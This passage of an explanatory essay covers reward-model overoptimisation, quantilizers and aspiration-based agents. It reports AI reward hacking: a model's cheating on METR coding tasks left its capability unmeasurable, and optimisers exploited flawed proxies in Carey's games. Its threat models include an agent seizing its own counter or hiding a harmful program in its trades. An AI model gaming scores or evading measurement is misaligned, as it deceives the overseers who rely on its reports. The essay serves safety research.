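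Rare disasters need a separate calculation, because a wider search is more likely to find them. Suppose one setting in 10,000 wrecks the paperclip machine, which loses 1,000 units, and also drives the counter to its highest reading. An agent that picks a setting at random loses 0.1 units on average. If it takes the best-scoring of 10 settings, the average loss is 1 unit. The average loss rises to 95 units for the best of 1,000 and 632 for the best of 10,000, because the chance that the candidates include the ruinous setting is then 63 per cent. The ordinary gain from the search, as computed above, is still below 3 units.

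This argument assumes that disastrous settings score well. If they score no better than others, the risk stays at one in 10,000 however many settings the agent tries. People who worry about power-seeking machines think disaster and high scores do go together, because an agent that controlled its own counter could make it show any number. A quantilizer limits how much selection can multiply this kind of risk by choosing at random from the higher-scoring part of a range of ordinary actions.

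An imperfect objective is therefore a reason to stop searching early only if its errors are heavy-tailed, its errors depend on an option's true value in an unfavourable way, or some catastrophic options score well. Where errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the owner should let the agent keep searching as long as this takes little time or compute.

### What happened when language models chased a score

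Researchers can measure the effect in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. A simpler way to use it is best-of-n, which means generating n answers to the same question and keeping the one with the highest score.

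Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then used the proxies to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

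To express how hard a method selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy P from the original policy Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all answers *y*.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers the original would rarely give. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

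The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it on a run up to n = 60,000, which it predicted well. It implies that the gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. If a proxy's peak came at the best of 30 answers, for example, about 69 per cent of the gain would be left at the best of 1,000 and none at the best of 46,000. Beyond that point the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

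Larger proxies and more data postponed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, showed the same rise and fall as best-of-n, but reached its peak at a much larger KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause a fall, as the arithmetic above shows. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are much longer than readers want.

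One example asks, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a rambling reply about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is evidently a proxy too. The experiment measures only how far the two models diverge from each other, so it misses any divergence from human judgement that they share.

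Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting answers. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

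### Penalties for leaving the original model

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, hoping to keep the model where its reward model is still accurate. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. The model stopped at an earlier point on the same curve and did not reach a better gold score for a given divergence, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

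Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors the penalty can fail altogether. Suppose the scores of the original model's answers follow the t distribution from the table, and a new policy matches that model except that one in a hundred of its answers scores over 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15, less than the divergence from picking the better of two answers. If instead one in 10,000 of its answers scores over 100,000, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence drops to about 0.002. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty, while its answers are on average no better than the original model's.

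Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for such tails. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score extremely highly. The best one they found was very improbable. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, comparable to picking the best of more than a million answers, but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so there may be sequences that exploit the model more effectively.

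Light tails make the result of Gao and colleagues harder to explain, because true quality should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and that whatever earns an answer an undeserved score also tends to make it bad. They expect heavy tails to matter more when the reward comes directly from the world. A trading program whose reward is its profit faces heavy-tailed returns, and capping the reward would remove its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

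### Best-of-n and its softened versions in 2026

In May 2026, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple worked out the largest gain in score that any method can achieve for a given KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compares this limit with actual methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful requests safely. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to the limit throughout, whereas two common reinforcement learning methods stayed well below it. The reward model that selected the answers also scored them, so the comparison measures how well each method raises the score, including by exploiting any faults in the reward model, and does not show whether the answers improved.

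Their theory also applies when the proxy is faulty. The policy that best trades off score against a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. If the proxy overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer's probability relative to an accurately rated one is e^(2/λ) times what it would be with a correct score. This factor grows quickly as the penalty weakens, from about 7 for λ = 1 to about 55 for λ = 0.5 and nearly 500 million for λ = 0.1.

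According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, averaging several reward models helps, and the remaining loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models. But their proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. Averaging would not remove an error that all the models share, as when ten paperclip counters of the same make all register the bent clip.

The same weights give a softened version of best-of-n, in which the agent draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, λ = 1 gives them chances of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. A very small λ makes the rule almost the same as ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ makes all the candidates almost equally likely.

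In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias tested both versions in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the largest gain in gold score across all strengths of selection.

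That peak rose very slowly with the amount of data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40 per cent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Softening the selection did not change the pattern. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

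Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling that explains the slow growth. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the data can support a gain of at most 3.3σ. The ceiling stops rising at a KL divergence of 5.3, which corresponds to the best of about 550 answers. A hundred times as much data would raise it to only about 4.5σ.

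The practical advice is to select harder only as the amount of data grows, and no faster than its logarithm. This is a reason to stop short of full optimisation even without heavy tails, because beyond a certain point further selection gains nothing and may do harm. That point is hard to find in practice, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to locate each peak, and a developer working for real people doesn't have one.

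### A score that the testers could not interpret

Gao and colleagues used models too weak to manipulate their reward models on purpose, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could. Current agents do look for ways to score without doing the work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates an agent's time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

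The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) put the time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, its usual rule, and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. The trade publication R&D World adds that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated.

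These figures show that the score did not reliably measure the work, but they do not support satisficing. A coding task that an agent either passes or fails already has a threshold, and the agent can meet it by cheating. A satisficer that takes the first solution to pass may even cheat sooner than an optimiser, if a loophole is easier to find than a correct solution.

### Repairing the objective instead

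The rival remedy is to keep optimising but correct the objective, on the view that the problem lies in treating a measurement as the goal. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, an agent that maximised the score would choose the option with a score of 30. An agent that knew how the errors were distributed would instead maximise the expected true value and choose the option with a score of 3. This second agent still optimises, but it needs no threshold to avoid suspiciously good results.

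Stuart Russell, who co-developed bounded optimality, built a general proposal on this idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them, which gives it a reason to accept supervision.

Suppose the paperclip agent finds a setting that doubles the count. It assigns a 90 per cent probability to the extra clips being good, a gain of 10 for the owner, and a 10 per cent probability to the setting ruining the machine, a loss of 40. Using the setting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the agent asks first and the owner forbids the setting whenever it is harmful, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Because the agent maximises expected value, it asks, even if the interruption is a loss of 1 for the owner.

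The argument depends on the agent being about as uncertain as it should be. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent, using the setting is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so it goes ahead without asking. The argument also depends on the owner's judgement. In the original case, with no penalty for interrupting her, asking stops being worthwhile once she gives the wrong answer more than about 31 per cent of the time. An agent that assigns zero probability to what the owner really wants can never learn it from her, however much evidence it sees. Correcting scores for error raises the same difficulty, because the agent must know the tail of the error distribution, where it has the least data.

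*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a related, practical idea by giving twelve models 64 tasks in software engineering and research. In the main example, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that only follows the instruction will charge customers twice. Each task had five requirements. The user's first instruction covered at most two, but the agent could work out all five from the project's files and test runs.

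The eight frontier models completed between 61 and 83 per cent of the tasks when the instruction listed every requirement. With the partial instruction, their first-attempt success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Liu and colleagues then compared a prompt that told the model to treat the instruction as the complete specification with one that told it to treat the instruction as evidence. The second prompt raised the share of requirements met by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Kimi-K3, for example, met 35 per cent of the requirements with the first prompt, 69 per cent with the second, and 92 per cent when it had the full list.

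Reading instructions as evidence therefore helps a good deal, but current models are not good at it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found that 72 went wrong because the agent mishandled evidence about the requirements. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. Making the agent write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models they tried this with. The researchers also made sure that the evidence was available, which it may not be in a real project.

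Satisficing requires less understanding from the agent but more from the designer, who has to know that options which are merely good enough are mostly harmless, and has to set the threshold where the score still tracks what people want. If the paperclip machine's counter goes wrong only at extreme readings, satisficing can protect the owner even when an agent looking for evidence of the fault would find none in the machine's records. It would not have helped the online shop's customers, because an agent that stops at the first retry module to meet the written instruction still charges them twice.

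## How does a quantilizer limit optimisation, and what does it guarantee?

A paperclip setting that trips the counter with scrap and produces a reading of nine thousand also passes a threshold of nine, so a threshold on the score does not by itself keep an agent away from such settings. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed limiting how much more often an agent takes any given action than an ordinary operator would. She called such an agent a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* presents it as a formal version of satisficing.

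### The procedure

A quantilizer chooses in four steps.

1. The designers supply a base distribution D, which gives each action *a* a probability D(a). This might be the probability that a human operator would take the action.
2. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility U(a), which it works out from the proxy objective.
3. It goes down the ranking from the top and keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
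4. It draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the base probability it kept for each.

Suppose the usual operator of the paperclip machine runs it slowly half the time, at medium speed 40 per cent of the time, fast 9 per cent and very fast 1 per cent. The expected counts at these speeds are 9, 10, 12 and 15. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps all of the very fast runs (1 per cent), all of the fast runs (9 per cent) and enough of the medium ones (10 per cent) to make up 20 per cent. It then runs the machine very fast with probability 5 per cent, fast with 45 per cent and at medium speed with 50 per cent. Its average count is 11.15, compared with 9.73 for the operator and 15 for a maximiser. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the operator, and with q = 0.01 it runs the machine very fast every time.

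A quantilizer needs a rule for actions that tie at the cut-off. Taylor's original definition orders tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that treats them equally. Under this formula, if 8 per cent of the base distribution scores above the cut-off, another 4 per cent ties at it, and q is 10 per cent, each tied action keeps half of its base probability.

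A quantilizer never takes an action to which the base distribution gives zero probability, however well it scores.

### Why hidden harm grows by a factor of 1/q at most

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. It is zero or positive, and nobody needs to know its value. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes *a*. In the last step, the agent divides the base probability of each kept action by q, and it gives the other actions no probability at all. So for every action

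Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a).

The left side is the expected hidden cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of choosing from the base distribution. An agent that draws from the top tenth therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and one that draws from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times.

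Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. The one that scores best on the proxy causes 1,000 units of harm, and the others cause none.

| Agent | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm per choice | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 1 | 9.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 2 | 18% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 63% |
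| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 | more than 99.9% |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

This is the worst case, because the harmful action is at the top of the ranking. If it came 500th, the quantilizers with q = 0.1 and q = 0.01 would never take it.

In this example, an agent that discarded its single best-scoring action would avoid the disaster. Discarding the top actions makes sense if the designers know that the proxy's errors grow quickly with the score. Taylor's design assumes nothing about which actions are harmful, so discarding the best-scoring ones would lower utility without improving the guarantee.

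### The most utility for a given bound

Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing gets more expected utility on the proxy while offering the same protection. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution D, the hidden cost might fall entirely on that action, and the expected cost would then exceed 1/q times the base cost. A rule that offers this protection against every possible cost must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the most expected utility within these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

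Other ways of staying close to a base distribution lack this protection. A common approach in reinforcement learning maximises a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that any such method that settles on one action can suffer unlimited losses when there are very many actions, because the base distribution may give that action a probability close to zero.

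A limit on the KL divergence also works differently from a quantilizer. In the heavy-tailed example from the last section, answers that score over 1,000 become about nine million times as likely as under the original model, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make them at most 100 times as likely, which keeps their probability to at most about one in nine million.

However, the limit on harm does not ensure that the agent does any good. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the actions in a very small top fraction may be no better on average than those in the base distribution.

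### Many choices in a row

Over the 100 choices in the table, the quantilizer raises the chance of at least one disaster from 9.5 to 63 per cent, which is less than a tenfold increase. The expected number of disasters rises exactly tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. The bound therefore holds over repeated choices as long as each choice does separate harm and the harms add up.

Some harms come only from a combination of choices. In Taylor's example, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution gives buying and selling a probability of one half each. A computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular sequence of a million trades can become 2^1,000,000 times as likely. An agent that wanted to run a harmful program could therefore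 write it without making an unusual trade. An agent that only quantilized each trade for profit would not do this, but a guarantee that applies to each trade separately would not rule it out.

The obvious remedy is to rank whole sequences of actions and quantilize once. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. All pairs are equally likely under the base distribution, and q = 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each number separately, both are above 0.875 and it earns 1.875 on average, but such pairs become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes the pair, it can pick any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. It then earns 1.67 on average, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

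Over longer sequences, choosing separately at each step leaves the agent little room to optimise. To keep the overall factor to ten across 100 separate choices, it would need a q of about 0.977 for each, so it could discard only the worst 2.3 per cent of its options each time. Ranking whole sequences allows more optimisation within the same limit, but there may be far too many sequences to rank.

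In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, proposed a version that lies between these two. She worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and the agent's actions affect which state comes next. She assumed that the hidden harm also belongs to states and adds up over time. Her agent chooses the policy π that maximises

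(average reward of π) − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states *s*).

Here Z_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state *s*, with later time discounted, and Z_σ(s) is the same share for a reference policy σ, such as that of a human operator. The number η is an upper limit on the average hidden harm under the reference policy. If the operator lets the machine run hot 1 per cent of the time and the new policy does so 5 per cent of the time, the ratio Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) for that state is 5 and the deduction is at least 5η.

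Kosoy proved that an algorithm can compute a quantilizing policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than optimising. The policy can depend on the current state alone, but unlike an optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

Her assumption covers the share trader only if the state includes the whole record of past trades. With a million trades there would be 2^1,000,000 possible records, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take far too long to run. The designers therefore have to know roughly which features of the past could matter for harm, and include those in the state instead.

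### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

The bound treats everything the proxy omits as harm, but Carey also allows for omitted benefits. He writes the true value of an action as U(a) + I(a), where U is the proxy and I is the value it omits. The designers know only that I averages at least −k in human demonstrations. Carey finds that which procedure has the best worst case depends on how good or bad I can be. In the table, E_D is the average over the demonstrations and E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's choices.

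| What the proxy omits | Best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q |
| Losses of at most c, gains of any size | Optimising or imitation, whichever is higher | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| Losses and gains of any size | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

Quantilizing can still be best when hidden gains are possible but limited. If these gains can be as large as g, the guarantee falls by a further g(1 − q)/q, which is 9g for q = 0.1.

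An example of the middle row is a program that plays a board game for fun, where the worst result is a lost game. Its owner can let it optimise if the potential gain outweighs that loss.

The last row is the most troubling for Taylor's design. Suppose the operator of the paperclip machine oils it as often as she runs it at full speed. Oiling has a hidden benefit of 100, and running at full speed does hidden damage of 100. The hidden value of her demonstrations averages zero, so k is zero and they look perfectly safe. But because oiling produces no clips, a quantilizer ranks it last, stops doing it, and runs the machine at full speed more often. Only an agent that copies her whole distribution of actions is sure to keep the oiling that offsets the damage.

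A narrow task may belong in the first row if people can describe nearly everything good about it in the proxy. An agent free to act in the world probably belongs in the last row, since its actions can have large consequences, both good and bad, that the proxy misses. Its designers then have to rely on imitation or find a reason to believe the hidden gains are small.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer environments where the proxy differs from the true score. In Mountain Car-RR, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper-RR, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward and stay up as long as possible, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball-RR, an Atari game, players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy is the game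 score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for time spent doing this.

Carey used recordings of people playing (901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball). He ranked these by proxy score and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. For comparison, he trained one network to copy all the recordings and used reinforcement learning to train another agent to maximise the proxy.

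The optimisers reached high proxy scores and low true scores in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Every quantilizer had a higher true score than the optimiser in the same environment.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation than against the optimisers. For the robot, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. With the car and in pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the optimisers, but true of imitation only for the robot.

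Pinball should have been the best case for the theory, since it is the only one where the omitted part can never be positive. Carey suggests that the results didn't match the theory because the agents had only a sample from the base distribution and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer's choices. The sample was also small, since the top hundredth of 380 recordings is about four games, compared with 38 runs for the robot. With five training runs per agent, the experiments show that quantilizing can avoid the worst exploits, but they give little reason to prefer it to copying people.

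### Finding a base distribution

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution D, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is a model of human behaviour, but a very accurate model may leave the agent little to choose from. If the model predicts the operator's next action with near certainty, D contains almost nothing else and the quantilizer imitates the operator. If the model is inaccurate, much of the variety in D comes from the model's mistakes, and the agent may select among actions that no person would take.

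Designers can get real variety by modelling many different operators, or by asking people to pick at random among several actions they consider safe. They could also drop the human model and give a higher base probability to actions that change the surroundings less. That requires a measure of impact, which may have errors of its own.

Ordinary actions may also be dangerous already. If an operator removes the safety guard once in 1,000 shifts to speed up the machine, a quantilizer based on that operator's behaviour may remove it once in 100. If the quantilizer also makes decisions a thousand times as fast as a person, the same tenfold increase means that a harm people caused once in a thousand years could happen every few weeks.

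According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. This could be common, since small decisions have distant effects that a sufficiently capable agent might foresee. The unforeseen good and bad effects of a person's actions may roughly cancel, but an agent that ranks actions by a proxy can cause up to 1/q times the bad effects with no guarantee of keeping the good ones, as in the example of the neglected oiling.

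These objections do not affect the proof, but they restrict its use to tasks that people already perform safely and in a variety of ways. Packing a box is probably such a task, but running a new kind of reactor is not, because there are no demonstrations and the first serious mistake may be disastrous.

### How small should q be?

A smaller q raises the proxy score and also the possible harm. If the proxy omits losses but no gains, and the designers know k, they can calculate the best compromise. Suppose proxy scores under the base distribution are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is

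1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k).

With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Imitation guarantees 0.48, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 guarantees only −1.005.

These are the same figures as for the house seller who pays 0.02 for each offer. A quantilizer can draw actions from the base distribution until one reaches the cut-off, which takes 1/q draws on average. In the worst case, the action it accepts carries as much hidden harm as all those draws together. The best cut-off therefore solves the same equation as the seller's, with hidden harm per draw in place of the payment per offer.

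k is harder to know than the cost of the seller's advertisement, because it is an average that may depend on disasters nobody has yet seen. If an operator works for 1,000 days without an accident, the daily risk may still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If k is really 0.1 in the example above, the agent with q = 0.2 guarantees only 0.4, no more than imitation does.

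Operators may not learn from experience in time to correct the mistake. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the table of 1,000 actions, an operator who moves from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong on the next choice. Each small reduction also seems to add little risk compared with the one before, so operators are continually tempted to make another.

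If an agent could set its own cut-off as it learns, its designers would not have to choose one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal may be wrong. It takes the cut-off as given and leaves the self-adjusting version as an open question.

An alternative to taking the top fraction q of actions is to keep every action that scores within, say, 10 per cent of the best. This excludes the many mediocre actions that a large q would admit, but Taylor's bound no longer holds. If faking the count scores a million clips and honest work scores fifteen, only fakes score within 10 per cent of the best. The variant is safer when the designers cap the proxy at a level that honest work can reach, because many harmless actions then score close to the maximum.

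### Is a quantilizer only an optimiser with a short memory?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose strategies must fit into a limited number of bits. A limit of n bits corresponds to a q of about 2^−n, so q = 0.01 corresponds to between six and seven bits, and q = one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits.

The argument works in both directions. If the base distribution favours short descriptions, any n-bit strategy has a base probability of roughly 2^−n, so the top 2^−n of the distribution must perform at least about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, a short program can generate a long list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. One from the top 2^−n should appear within about the first 2^n entries, so an optimiser can specify it with about n bits by giving its position in the list. MIRI's researchers had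 already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it, so the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too.

Thirty bits may be enough to specify "run the program at this address", and a quantilizer with q = one in a billion offers little protection if the base distribution includes such strategies. But the equivalence holds only up to a fixed number of extra bits, and 20 extra bits change both q and the bound on harm by a factor of about a million.

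The objection also compares only the two agents' scores. An optimiser limited to seven bits always takes the strategy it ranks highest, even if a human operator would take it only once in a million years. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes that strategy at most 100 times as often as the operator would. The objection is therefore strong when the base distribution covers all possible programs, but weak when it covers what people actually do.

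### Quantilizing with language models

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so it provides a base distribution. A developer can draw 100 answers from the model, score them with a reward model and return one of the ten best at random. Taylor's bound holds exactly for this procedure. Each of the 100 draws has at most a one in ten chance of being returned, so no answer becomes more than 100 × 1/10 = 10 times as likely as under the original model.

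By the same reasoning, best-of-10 also makes no answer more than ten times as likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the exact factor for best-of-n as n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of all answers that score lower than the one in question. The factor reaches n only for the top answer, so best-of-n favours other high-scoring answers less than the bound permits. On average, an answer from best-of-10 scores higher than about 91 per cent of all answers, compared with about 95 per cent for a random pick from the ten best of 100, but the second method needs ten times as many draws. A quantilizer with q = one in a million would need at least a million draws, or a search method that might not preserve the bound.

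*Quantilization*, an entry on the AI safety and rationality forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. That is fair for agents that make long sequences of decisions, but drawing and ranking answers is easy. It is much harder to find out how harmful the original model already is. If one in 10,000 of a coding agent's plans deletes something important and such plans score well, picking from the top-scoring 1% may raise the rate to one in 100.

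Recent work has tested close relatives of the quantilizer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate movements grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high. The paper examines softened best-of-n as a remedy and cites studies in which such softening made language models exploit reward models less.

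Softened best-of-n has the same purpose as quantilizing, but it still favours the highest-scoring candidates, whereas a quantilizer chooses with equal probability among the candidates it keeps. If a quantilizer keeps the ten best answers and one of them has a wildly inflated score, it returns that answer one time in ten. Softened best-of-n may return it almost every time unless the softening is strong.

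*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers whose quality is uncertain, because a reward model may be accurate only on answers typical of the language model. This can remove an answer with an inflated score, whereas a quantilizer only makes it rarer, but it works only if the method can detect unfamiliar answers. A quantilizer does not need to detect them, so it still limits the damage from errors that nobody has learned to recognise.

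## How does an agent act on a target instead of a maximum?

A quantilizer still ranks actions by their scores, so it puts a paperclip setting that makes the counter read nine thousand at the top of its list. That setting is a failure for an agent whose goal is a reading of nine. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that designs agents with goals of this kind. The project's example is a system for managing the climate that must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

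The project calls these target values and ranges aspirations. Simon's aspiration level was only a minimum, so an agent that satisfices in his sense accepts a surplus. The bandit rule that Shinriki and colleagues studied even favours a surplus, since of two equally well-tried actions the agent takes the one that yields more reward. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) extends this rule to neural networks. Heitzig's agents, by contrast, do not assume that more is better. The quantity they track may be a temperature, a client's weight or a stock of apples.

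### Meeting a target on average

The simplest of these agents has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. This constrains only the average, so the paperclip agent could use the faulty setting one time in a thousand and otherwise do nothing, since 0.001 × 9,000 = 9. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives a worse example, in which a machine told to restore the pre-industrial temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature meets the target.

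The team therefore looked for a procedure that meets the average through more moderate actions. The agent needs a model of its task with finitely many states, none of which it can revisit. The model must give the probability of each result of each action, and how much the tracked quantity changes in reaching that result. The agent then follows these steps.

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, it computes the lowest and highest expected total that it could still attain from each state, and after each action in that state.
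2. It checks that the target lies within the range of the starting state. If it does not, no policy can meet it.
3. It gives each available action a provisional target. This is the current target if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
4. It picks one action whose provisional target L is no higher than the current target T, and another whose provisional target H is no lower. It takes the higher one with probability (T − L)/(H − L) and the lower one otherwise.
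5. It passes a rescaled target to the state in which it finds itself. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

In the team's worked example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three, so the average it can achieve there ranges from 3 to 6 apples. Walking always gets the robot to the market, so it has the same range. The bus arrives before closing time only two times in three, so its range is 2 to 4. Staying at home yields no apples.

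If the robot considers taking the bus and staying at home, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus is the only option whose range contains the target of 2.5. That target is a quarter of the way along the bus's range of 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. If the bus is late, the new target is zero. The average is therefore 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, which matches the original target.

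The robot may instead consider walking and staying at home. Walking has a provisional target of 3 and staying has a target of 0, so it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. The table compares these plans with the crude method of choosing at random between the highest and lowest possible totals.

| Plan | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
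| Walk or stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
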